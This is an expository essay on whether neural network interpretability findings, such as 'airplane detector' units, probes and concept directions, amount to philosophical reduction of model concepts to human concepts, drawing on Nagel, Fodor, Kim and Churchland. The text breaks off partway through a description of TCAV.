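# Do interpretability explanations reduce a model's concepts to human ones?

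## What it means to say that a model's concept is a human one

A neural network is a program that gets most of its behaviour from training on examples. Its builders choose its general layout and training data, but they do not write the steps by which it turns an input into an output, and they usually cannot say what those steps are. Interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. Its results often match some part of a network to a concept that people already have. For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfield, hangar and runway. The training data contained no label for airplanes, but one of the network's internal units, number 150, responded much more strongly to airplanes than to other objects, and the researchers described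 it as an airplane detector.

Describing a unit in a network as an "airplane" unit could mean several things. It could mean only that the unit's output tends to rise when there is an airplane in the picture, or also that the network relies on the unit when it classifies a scene as an airfield. A stronger claim is that the unit picks out exactly the things that people call airplanes. The strongest is that the network has acquired the same concept of an airplane that people have. This last claim would amount to a reduction, because it would show that what people can say about something in one vocabulary follows from, or is identical with, what they can say about it in another. It is an open question whether interpretability research ever achieves such a reduction, and whether it helps that people had the concept before anyone looked inside the network.

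### Units, activations and directions

The basic part of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. In an image network like the one Bau and colleagues studied, a unit is a filter, which repeats one small calculation at every position in the picture, producing a map of numbers. Their network has 13 layers of such filters, with 512 in the last.

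A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one input. A layer of *d* neurons computes *d* numbers, which form a vector in *d*-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space. If *h* is the activation and *φ* is a vector of length one along a direction, the product *φ*ᵀ*h* (multiply matching entries, then add the results) measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

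Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) mentions one that responds to a mix of cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than a layer has neurons. A feature is the unit of analysis, usually a direction, that researchers take to stand for one distinction the network makes.

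A layer of two neurons can represent three features by encoding them as the directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A later layer that sets negative values to zero then correctly recovers the first feature alone. If two features occur together, each registers at only half strength, so this encoding works best when features rarely occur together. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to three unrelated features, because its value changes with each of them.

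Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treat superposition as unproven for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature. They are also cautious about directions, which suit some concepts but not others. They point out that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of the ways the model encodes refusal, or only part of the encoding. This is a reason to be cautious about saying that a direction is a concept.

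Two kinds of experiment connect structures like these to concepts. One uses a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a layer's activations. A linear probe computes *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where training sets *W* and *b*, and *g* converts the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on fresh inputs, the property is decodable from that layer. What else one can infer is "less obvious" (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). A probe for parts of speech may succeed by tracking how common a word is, since the two correlate, and a very flexible probe may compute the property from other information. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Even a probe that passes this check may be reading information that no later layer uses.

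The other kind of experiment is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the activations and observes the effect on later computation or output. The experimenter can set a unit to zero, copy in the activation from a different input, or add a multiple of some direction. To delete what a probe with weight vector *w* detects, the experimenter replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*ᵀ*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, which has no component along *w*. A change in the output is evidence that the network was using what the experimenter altered, but it is not conclusive, because the intervention may have disturbed several features at once. An unchanged output is not conclusive either, since the network may have a second way to produce it.

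### What counts as having a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sidesteps the dispute by describing concepts in terms of what they do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and whoever has learned it can tell which, more or less competently. He calls this its abstractional role. A concept is also used to perform tasks, which he calls its functional role. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has not seen before, and she may have it only in part, for positive numbers but not negative ones.

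We can specify how a concept sorts things by its extension or its intension. The extension is the set of things the concept applies to; Freiesleben's example is defining *metro* by pointing to every metro system on earth. The intension is the meaning that determines what the concept applies to, for example, that a tree has a stem, grows roots and is made of wood. Interpretability methods mostly work with samples of extensions, and a sample can fit more than one meaning. If the only orange things in a set of pictures are basketballs, a direction that separates the basketball pictures from the rest may encode *orange*. Räz makes the same point about the airplane unit. The part of a picture that people recognise as a plane is also a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network may be sorting by those features.

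On Freiesleben's undemanding test, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. *Smartphone* was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and the hunting concepts of 100,000 years ago are probably lost to us. A model concept is a distinction that a trained network encodes internally and uses in producing its outputs, whether or not people have a word for it. The two are worth defining separately. At one point Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any model representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so a feature in this sense matches a human concept by definition. Their definition of a concept is more careful, because it includes reusable units of information for which people have no natural description.

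Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the input contains instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's functional role in the prediction. He uses "represent" in the sense in which the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, which doesn't imply a mind, and he allows that most representation is approximate. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt the two conditions as a working test for features of language models. This test is stricter than the usual labelling procedure, in which a second language model labels each feature after reading texts on which the feature is active. Such a label is based only on the first condition and doesn't take into account how the feature affects the output.

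Harding proposed a rival list of conditions in 2023, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. An activation pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Freiesleben has no equivalent of the third condition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates misrepresentation with a variable that records whether two faces have the same expression. If both faces smile and an experimenter sets the variable to "different", the variable misrepresents the faces and makes the output wrong.

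However, a unit's response can be wrong only relative to a standard. Suppose that unit 150 were active for a seagull against a bright sky. One could count this as a false alarm about airplanes or as a correct response to winged shapes in general. The unit's activations do not settle which it is, because the seagull is a mistake only if one has already decided that the concept is *airplane*. *Representation in large language models* raises a further worry against Harding about tying representation to a single task. If a system really represents something, that should help explain its behaviour across the range of tasks where the thing matters. Testing a unit only on sorting scenes falls well short of showing this.

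### Four claims of rising strength

These distinctions separate four claims that the word "is" tends to run together. Each takes the previous one for granted.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the model. A probe supports this claim, and so does a threshold on one unit. A threshold on unit 150 separated airplane photographs from photographs of other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. This measure gives both groups equal weight, and guessing scores 50%.

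The claim that a model uses information about a concept is stronger than the claim that it carries that information, and only interventions can support the stronger claim. Even when a model uses the information, the label we give its concept can still be wrong. For example, a network that relies on shiny tubes to recognise airfields carries and uses information about airplanes, because most of the tubes in its pictures are airplanes, but "airplane" would be the wrong label for its concept.

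The next claim is that the structure applies to the same things as the target concept, meaning the human concept the explanation links it to. High accuracy on one collection of photographs shows agreement only on that collection, so testing this claim requires counting both misses and false alarms on inputs that separate the concept from what usually accompanies or resembles it, such as airplanes indoors, runways without airplanes, gliders, and birds.

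The strongest claim is that the structure is the human concept, including its meaning. For Räz, having a concept's meaning includes representing some of its inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. For airplanes, these would include relations to wings, flight, pilots and passengers. A scene classifier may well encode the relation between airplanes and airfields, but encoding most of the others would do little to help it classify scenes, and examining one unit in isolation could not show that it had encoded them. Freiesleben reports Boge's proposal that networks develop proxies that take over a concept's inferential role in certain contexts without capturing its semantics. This proposal fits the scene classifier better.

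Only the claims that a network's internal structure applies to the same things as a human concept, or that the two are identical, are candidates for reduction. Knowing that a network contains or uses information about airplanes does not show which things the structure applies to, so no statement about airplanes follows from a statement about the structure. If the structure and the concept apply to the same things, one can at least infer "there is an airplane here" from "the unit is active here", and the reverse. These inferences need a bridge principle, a statement that links a term of one vocabulary to a term of another. It is doubtful that applying to the same things is enough for reduction, since two terms can do so by accident.

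### Where human recognition comes in

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the field's methods by where they start. A concept-first method, of which probing is the standard example, starts with a human concept and looks for a matching structure in the model. Someone has to name the concept and label examples of it before the search begins, so the method can find only what people were already looking for. A structure-first method breaks the network into parts, describes what each part does, and then tests the description, so the human concept is introduced only at the description step. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), for example, paid workers named what the units of a scene network responded to and marked which images fitted the name. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the study's threshold for precision.

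When researchers start from the model's structure, people still supply the concept, and supplying it afterwards creates its own risk. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that people who look at the examples that activate a unit most strongly may project their own categories onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones. It cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even directions that researchers pick arbitrarily often yield plausible descriptions. If a language model does the labelling instead, the labels are still words that people understand.

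The airplane unit falls between the two types. The filters existed before anyone labeled them, but Bau and colleagues scored each one against a fixed list of 1,825 visual concepts and gave it the label with the highest score. Räz compares this to choosing the best of a bad lot, because the top candidate may still be false if the true one is missing from the list.

Researchers who fix a concept in advance, with labelled examples, can make a definite prediction about the network that may turn out to be wrong, whereas a description written after seeing the examples can be adjusted to fit them. But these researchers can still try one layer, direction or type of probe after another until something fits, so fixing the concept first strengthens the evidence only to the extent that this search was limited. It also doesn't ensure that the network's concept has the same boundaries as the human one,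 and Freiesleben thinks it encourages confirmation bias.

### Four questions to ask of any match

Much therefore depends on details that the phrase "is an airplane detector" leaves out. Four questions bring them into view.

1. Who chose the human concept, and when? It may have come from the experimenter before the search, from a fixed list, from a person looking at examples afterwards, or from a language model.

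2. What link did the researchers claim? "Contains information about", "uses", "applies to the same things as" and "is" need different evidence, and a paper's title may claim more than its experiments tested.

3. How freely could they choose the mapping? Every match relies on an alignment map, a function that translates the model's internal states into values of the variables in a human-written description. A threshold on one unit leaves little freedom. At the other extreme, Barez and colleagues cite a finding by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex map can match even a randomly initialised network to the description of interest. A match of that kind has no faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes.

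4. What result would have refuted the claim? Freiesleben complains that researchers are often too vague about representation to offer testable hypotheses, and he names the evidence that would persuade him about individual units: a network in which units are active together with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in the prediction. If removal left that role intact, the claim would fail his test.

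## What reduction and grounding require in the philosophy of science

Philosophers developed most of their ideas about reduction by studying cases in which one science explained the laws of another. They discuss the case of heat most. By the early nineteenth century physicists could measure the temperature of a gas and state laws about it without knowing what gases consist of. Maxwell, Boltzmann and others later derived such laws from assumptions about moving molecules. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel used this example to set out general conditions for reduction. Most later accounts amend his conditions or reject one of them.

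For Nagel, to reduce a theory or a set of experimental laws is to explain it by another theory, usually from a different subject. This is straightforward when the two share a vocabulary, as when Newton's mechanics describes falling stones and orbiting planets in the same terms. Explaining the temperature of a gas by the theory of molecules is harder, because that theory refers to mass, position and speed but not to temperature. Apart from some logical trivialities, a valid argument cannot reach a conclusion about temperature from premises that don't contain the term.

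He therefore sets two formal conditions. *Connectability* requires a bridge principle, an additional assumption that relates the missing term, here "temperature", to terms in the molecular theory. *Derivability* requires that the laws about temperature follow logically from the molecular theory and the bridge principle.

### From molecules to the gas law

In modern notation the law for ideal gases is *pV* = *NkT*, where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* a constant. To derive it, suppose that the gas consists of *N* tiny elastic molecules of mass *m* in a cubic box with sides of length *L*. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed *v*ₓ bounces back and transfers a momentum of 2*mv*ₓ to the wall. It returns after a time of 2*L*/*v*ₓ, so its average force on the wall is *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Adding up the forces from all the molecules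 and dividing by the wall's area, *L*², gives a pressure of *Nm*⟨*v*ₓ²⟩/*V*, where the angle brackets stand for the mean over the molecules. If the molecules move equally in all directions, ⟨*v*ₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨*v*²⟩. With *E* for the mean kinetic energy, ½*m*⟨*v*²⟩, the result is

*pV* = (2/3)*NE*.

The derivation still doesn't mention temperature. Reaching the gas law requires the bridge principle *E* = (3/2)*kT*, which makes mean kinetic energy proportional to temperature. Substituting it gives *pV* = *NkT*.

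Nagel thinks this bridge principle is either a convention that physicists adopt or a factual hypothesis that needs evidence, depending on how they set out the theory. If temperature is the only measurable quantity that they connect to molecular energy, no experiment can test the connection. If they also connect other parts of the theory to viscosity and heat flow, they can calculate the energy without a thermometer and check whether it is proportional to the temperature. Nagel rules out a third possibility, that the principle is true because of what its words mean. People who say that a glass of milk is at 10 °C know what they are talking about, and most of them are not talking about molecules.

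The same distinction applies to networks. A researcher who decides to call unit 150 "the airplane unit" has adopted a convention. The name becomes a hypothesis once there is a way to test whether the unit encodes airplanes without relying on the responses that suggested the name.

Nagel argues that redefining a term changes what a derivation proves. If physicists define temperature as mean molecular energy, they can derive the gas law without a bridge principle, but the result is no longer about what the old law was about, even though the wording is the same. Similarly, anyone who stretches "airplane" to cover whatever the unit responds to can prove that the unit detects airplanes only in that new sense of the word.

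The two formal conditions are also too easy to meet if any premises are allowed, so Nagel adds that the reducing theory needs evidence of its own. He thinks few physicists would have been impressed if the molecular theory had implied only this one gas law, because the only evidence for the bridge principle would have been the law it helped to derive. But with the added assumptions that molecules take up space and attract each other, the theory also implies van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. Physicists could also calculate the number of molecules in a litre of gas from measurements of heat, of Brownian motion and of crystals, and the results agreed. An alignment map that matches a network to a human description on one set of inputs and predicts nothing further would fail this requirement, which is relevant to the complaint that such maps are too easy to find.

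### Correlation, biconditional or identity

Bridge principles vary in strength. Some state only a correlation, that two terms tend to apply to the same things. Others are conditionals, such as "if the molecules of a gas have mean energy *E*, the gas has temperature *T*", or biconditionals, which add the converse. An identity statement is stronger still, because it is true only if the two terms name the same property.

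The equation for temperature does not settle which of these holds. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* that it states only that two numbers are proportional, and that it makes no sense to multiply a property by 2/(3*k*). He also notes that plasma and radiation have temperatures although they do not consist of molecules. So a certain mean molecular energy is sufficient for a certain temperature, but not necessary.

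One-way links of this kind are not enough to derive a psychological law. Suppose psychologists have a law that everything with property *P* later has property *P\**, and neuroscientists find two brain states, *N*₁ and *N*₂, that are each sufficient for *P* and each lead to a state sufficient for *P\**. This explains why *P* leads to *P\** when it arises from *N*₁ or *N*₂, but the law covers every case of *P*, and *P* might arise in some third way. As Kistler argues, the derivation also needs a link in the other direction, from *P* to the brain states.

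If a unit in a network sometimes activates when there is no airplane (a false alarm), then "the unit is active" does not imply "there is an airplane". The reverse implication fails if the unit sometimes stays inactive when there is one (a miss). Both implications must hold before researchers can replace "airplane" with "active unit" in a generalisation about the network.

Even a biconditional can hold without an identity. In philosophers' stock example, all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, makes a similar point about minds. Even if psychological and physical terms always applied together as a matter of law, psychological events could still accompany physical ones without being physical themselves. He therefore takes a serious reductionist's bridge laws to state identities between events.

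### When one concept has many physical forms

Fodor argued that most sciences do not reduce to physics even if everything is physical. On the view he attacks, a law of economics of the form "*S*₁ brings about *S*₂" reduces to physics if there is a physical law "*P*₁ brings about *P*₂" and bridge laws that link *S*₁ with *P*₁ and *S*₂ with *P*₂. His example is Gresham's law, usually summed up as "bad money drives out good", which he treats as a generalisation about monetary exchanges. These exchanges can involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and to be used in a law, the list would also have to cover every possible kind of money.

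Fodor doubts that a list like this can appear in a law of physics. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. So *monetary exchange* corresponds to no physical kind, even though each monetary exchange is a physical event, a view he calls token physicalism. He thinks reduction should aim instead to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of economics or psychology.

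The argument has a counterpart in interpretability. If two networks with different random starting weights encode airplanes along different directions, then no single direction is *the* airplane concept. But a direction could still be the airplane concept within one network. Kim is the best-known defender of such limited claims. As Kistler describes his proposal, psychology could reduce "locally" to the biology of each species. Temperature gives some support to this reply, since it also has more than one physical basis and philosophers still treat its reduction in gases as a standard example.

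Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, argue that the local reductions proposed by Lewis and Kim do not amount to the reduction of a theory. This limitation matters little for most interpretability papers, since they make claims about one trained network. It is a problem for anyone who concludes from one network that "the airplane concept" has a certain structure in networks generally.

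### Kim's three steps

Kim also proposed a method of reduction that does not start from bridge laws. It has three steps:

1. Define the target property by its causal role, that is, by what typically causes it and what it typically brings about.
2. Find what plays that role in the domain to which one wants to reduce it.
3. Explain how it does so.

To reduce genes, for example, one defines a gene as whatever passes heritable traits from parents to offspring, finds that stretches of DNA do this, and explains how by describing how DNA is copied and how cells use it to make proteins. No law has to connect genes with DNA, because anything that plays the role counts as a gene by definition. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*, Kim held that defining a property by its role in this way was sufficient for reducing it. The approach draws on functionalism, which Endicott's *Multiple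 Realizability* describes as the view that a process is mental because of its function, not its material.

For the scene classifier, the first step might define the target as a state that airplanes in a photograph typically cause and that raises the network's score for "airfield". The second step would be to find a unit that meets this definition, by measuring its responses and then removing it. Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept roughly cover these first two steps. The third step would be to trace how earlier filters make the unit respond to airplanes and how later layers use its output.

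What has been reduced then depends on how much the definition includes. If a unit met this small definition perfectly, researchers could rightly claim to have reduced an airplane *detector*. To reduce the human concept of an airplane, they would have to define its much larger role, most of which is irrelevant to classifying scenes.

### When the old concept has to change

Patricia Churchland (1982), in *Mind-brain reduction*, argues that the vocabulary being reduced is often flawed, although the discussion so far assumes it is sound. In her account, a new theory implies an "image" of the old one, a set of statements that resemble the old laws to varying degrees. Scientists keep the old terms when the resemblance is close, and identify what they refer to with things in the new theory. They drop the terms when it is poor, as chemists dropped phlogiston and physicists dropped caloric, the fluid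 that heat was once thought to be. Most cases lie in between. Paul Churchland defended a similar view.

Newton's theory corrects Kepler's third law only slightly. Kepler held that the cube of a planet's mean distance from the sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every planet. Kistler explains that one can derive from Newton's theory only that this ratio is proportional to the combined mass of the sun and the planet, and only if one ignores the pull of the other planets. Kepler's law is therefore false, but it is very nearly true because the sun is so much heavier than any planet. Even Jupiter adds only about 0.1% to the sun's mass.

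Churchland's example of a larger change is mass, which in Newton's theory belongs to an object by itself but in relativity depends on the frame of reference. She concludes that "mass" cannot refer to the same property in both theories. The example is disputable, since physicists who use "mass" only for rest mass do not think it varies in this way. Genes may be a better example. Kistler reports that molecular biology split the old concept into three, for the units of mutation, recombination and function. A search for the one thing that genes "really are" would therefore have failed.

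Churchland sees no useful formal test for when enough of an old theory survives to justify an identity, and does not think the lack of one matters much. It matters more in interpretability, where researchers often test whether a network has a concept people already have. If they may correct that concept whenever it fails to fit, no result can count against the claim. Churchland's account offers a safeguard by requiring the new theory to explain why the old one worked as well as it did. Researchers who replace a target concept with a corrected one, as some did with a model trained on Othello moves, should be able to show where the two differ and why the original fitted so much of the data.

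### Mechanisms at several levels

Many philosophers of biology think about explanation in terms of mechanisms, where earlier writers thought in terms of theories and laws. To explain how a heart pumps blood, one identifies its parts, what each part does and how they work together. Each part may have a mechanism of its own. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) recommends studying trained networks in this way, much as biologists study organisms. Its main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted the neurons in its early layers into families, then traced the connections back from the neurons that respond to curves. They found that filters for small oriented edges feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors.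 This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call this reduction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the label in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They hold that no level of description is more real than another, and that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Kästner and Crook are less opposed to the term and say that studying how a whole system is organised is compatible with reductionist methods. Weiskopf goes further in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience* and treats mechanistic explanation as one form of reduction. Such an explanation keeps the entities that psychologists describe, maps each onto a part of the brain, and uses the workings of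 those parts to explain psychological phenomena.

The disagreement is partly about the word, but Weiskopf's version also requires each element of the psychological model to match a distinct part of the brain, and he gives an example where this seems not to happen. Psychologists distinguish memory for facts, for particular episodes and for one's own life. In brain imaging studies, retrieving any of the three involved the same network of regions. One could conclude that psychologists drew a false distinction, or that the distinction is real but doesn't match the anatomy. Similarly, a neural network's units might not match a set of human concepts, even if a mechanistic explanation is correct about what each unit does.

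### Two vocabularies for content

Nearly all of these examples explain something at a higher level in terms of what it consists of at a lower one. Gases consist of molecules, and brains consist of neurons. Saying that a model's concept is a human concept is different. A person's concept of an airplane and a scene classifier's concept of one are both ways of sorting things in the world, and neither is made up of parts of the other.

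Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a unit or a direction, and the content is what it represents. They complain that researchers use "feature" for both. The claim "Unit 150 is an airplane detector" also combines two links. The first is from the unit's activations to whatever the unit represents, perhaps shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Like the link between molecules and temperature, it goes from a lower-level description to a higher-level one. The second is from what the unit represents to what people mean by "airplane", and neither of these is at a lower level than the other.

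Much of Nagel's account still applies to the link between contents. Researchers have to state the link explicitly, say in which direction it holds, and find evidence for it beyond the data that suggested it. Derivability also has a counterpart. If researchers establish that activity in unit 150 raises the network's score for "airfield", and have good evidence that the unit is active exactly when the picture contains an airplane, they can derive that adding an airplane to a picture will raise the score, other things being equal. This generalisation is in ordinary words, and they can test it by editing photographs.

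But the generalisation is about the network. It does not explain what airplanes are or how people come to recognise them, whereas the molecular theory did explain why gases behave as they do. Weiskopf requires a reduction to be directional, meaning that one side's existence and explanations depend on the other's. A match between two contents has no such direction. If the unit and the word pick out exactly the same things, we can translate either into the other, and which one we call the reduced term depends only on our interests. People usually translate from the model to the human word because they understand the word.

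Interpretability also has fewer laws against which to test a reduction. Physicists had a body of laws about heat before anyone derived them from mechanics, and each law provided a separate test of the bridge principle. Most human concepts have no such theory, only a loose collection of inferences. Mathematics and board games are exceptions, because one can write down exact rules and check whether the model's concept obeys them.

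### Metaphysical grounding and symbol grounding

Philosophers use "grounding" for a relation of dependence between facts. A ball is red and round *in virtue of* being red and being round, so these two facts ground the fact that it is both. They do not cause it, since no process leads from them to it. Most philosophers hold that grounding is asymmetric, meaning that if one fact grounds another, the second does not ground the first.

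Identity, by contrast, is symmetric. If temperature is mean molecular energy, then mean molecular energy is temperature, and it is unclear how either could depend on the other, since it would then depend on itself. One solution, from Gideon Rosen's *Metaphysical Dependence* (2010), is to distinguish facts more finely than things. A figure is a square in virtue of having four equal sides and four right angles, even though being a square is nothing more than this. Anyone who claims that two things are identical and that one depends on the other needs an account of this kind.

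In a neural network, grounding relates a vehicle, such as a vector, to its content, which is what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a vector represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. It might be the vector's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations. On any of these answers, facts about the network and its surroundings ground a fact about content, and the dependence runs one way. The model's concept does not stand in this relation to the human one. A unit may have learned to detect airplanes because people took and sorted photographs of them, but this causal history grounds what the unit represents only if one's theory of content includes such histories. Even then, the unit's content may differ from the human concept's.

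*Symbol grounding* is a different problem with a similar name. Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words and never to the things the words refer to. Harnad asks how symbols could have meaning that does not depend on somebody interpreting them. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the vectors inside language models. They argue that some of these vectors could refer to things in the world, even in models without cameras or other sensors, if they carry information about those things and training has given them the function of doing so.

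Solving this problem would not reduce a model's concepts to human ones. A vector might refer to real airplanes and still sort borderline cases differently from the way people do. Even if a direction sorted a set of sentences exactly as a human word would, it could still be doubtful whether the direction referred to anything.

### Whether people must have the concept first

Each of these accounts of reduction requires someone to specify what is being reduced. Nagel asks for terms whose meanings are already fixed by the practice of their own science, and Kim's first step is to define the property to be reduced. Fodor says that even if brains were out in the open, "we wouldn't know what to look for", because nobody yet has a theory that would classify neural events in psychological terms.

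Philosophers disagree about how much this understanding of the target contributes to the explanation. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, hold that it is essential. On their view, if the lower-level facts explain the facts about water, then someone who knew enough of those lower-level facts and understood the word "water" could work out the facts about water by reasoning alone. Understanding the word requires only the ability to tell, from a sufficiently full description of a situation, whether there is any water in it, and not a definition of water.

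Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, had criticised earlier versions of this view. They argue that scientists accept that water is H₂O because the identity makes for a simpler and more powerful theory overall, not because they deduce it from the concept of water. They imagine historians who discover that the events in Mark Twain's life are exactly those in Samuel Clemens's. The best explanation is that the two are the same man, and the historians can see this without analysing either name. Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone who has the lower-level facts can weigh up simplicity by reasoning.

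The dispute affects what one should expect from a finished explanation of a network. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, someone who fully understood a network and also understood "airplane" could say whether the network has that concept, and lasting uncertainty would mean that the explanation is missing something. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the identity is justified only if it explains the data better than its rivals do, including the cases where the unit's activity doesn't match the word's application. Current practice looks more like the second view, since researchers compare labels by how well they predict a unit's behaviour. On both views, people need to understand the concept by the time they assess the explanation, but their having had it before the research began doesn't count as evidence.

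Philosophers of science have long separated how someone arrives at a hypothesis from what justifies it, a distinction that Hans Reichenbach named in 1938. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene as a ring after dreaming of a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene reacts. A familiar concept can likewise suggest a hypothesis for researchers to try.

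The work on curve detectors shows the two stages. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and the images suggested curves. Kästner and Crook warn that relying on such pictures alone invites confirmation bias. The researchers then checked the neurons' responses to natural photographs. They also used artificial images to test the rival hypothesis that the neurons detect only a limited set of curved objects, and the responses stayed the same when the fill and colour changed. Finally, one of them built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, following the structure they had found, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Any of these tests could have counted against the label, and none would have been weaker if "curve" had been a new word.

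That last possibility is plausible. Kästner and Crook consider the objection that people may lack the concepts they would need to describe a network, and reply that scientists invent new concepts all the time. They cite Schubert and colleagues (2021), who studied neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to places in an image where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. No everyday word existed for this, so the researchers called the neurons high-low frequency detectors. Anyone who understands the description can make new images of this kind and check whether the neurons respond to them.

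## Airplane units and stripe directions in image classifiers

Much of the early work on matching networks to human concepts used image classifiers, partly because anyone can check a label by looking at pictures. Two methods from 2017 were especially influential. Network Dissection compares each unit with a fixed list of concepts, while TCAV searches for a direction that encodes a concept the user chooses. In both, people specify the possible concepts with labelled examples before looking inside the network.

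### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the procedure that the 2020 study of unit 150 later revised. They started with a large collection of pictures in which people had marked the pixels that show each concept, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit they set a threshold so high that the unit's activation exceeds it only about half a percent of the time. The pixels where the activation is above the threshold form the unit's active region. The score for a unit and a concept measures how well this region coincides with the labelled one:

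IoU = Σ |*A*(*x*) ∩ *C*(*x*)| / Σ |*A*(*x*) ∪ *C*(*x*)|

*A*(*x*) is the set of active pixels in picture *x*, *C*(*x*) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and both sums run over all the pictures. IoU stands for "intersection over union". Each unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose there are only three pictures. In the first, an airplane covers 1,000 pixels and the unit is active on 600, of which 400 lie on the airplane, so the two regions together cover 1,200. The second has no airplane, but the unit is active on 300 pixels of a crane. In the third, an airplane covers 500 pixels and the unit is inactive. The score is 400/(1,200 + 300 + 500), or 0.2, so the unit would easily qualify as an airplane unit.

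Both false alarms and misses lower the score, but the cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. On the project page, Bau and colleagues show two airplane units from a ResNet network with scores of 0.172 and 0.156. Regions of equal size that score 0.172 share about 29% of their area. A low score can also come from either kind of error. A unit that was active only on airplane tails would score about 0.2 if tails made up a fifth of the labelled area. A unit that covered whole airplanes but gave many false alarms could get the same score.

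With many units and a long list of concepts, some units will overlap with a concept by accident. Bau and colleagues therefore compared the units with random combinations of units. They rotated the axes of a layer's activation space so that each new axis mixed many of the old ones, without losing any information. If concepts had no special connection to single units, the new axes should match about as many concepts as the old ones did. They matched fewer, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the same method, concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of axes would be. This is good evidence that the units as a group are special, though it doesn't show that any particular label is right.

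### Finding a direction for stripes

Been Kim and colleagues presented TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Suppose a user wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

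The next step is to measure how the network's zebra score depends on that direction. If *s*(*h*) is the score as a function of the activation *h*, the sensitivity for a picture is

*S* = ∇*s*(*h*) · *v*.

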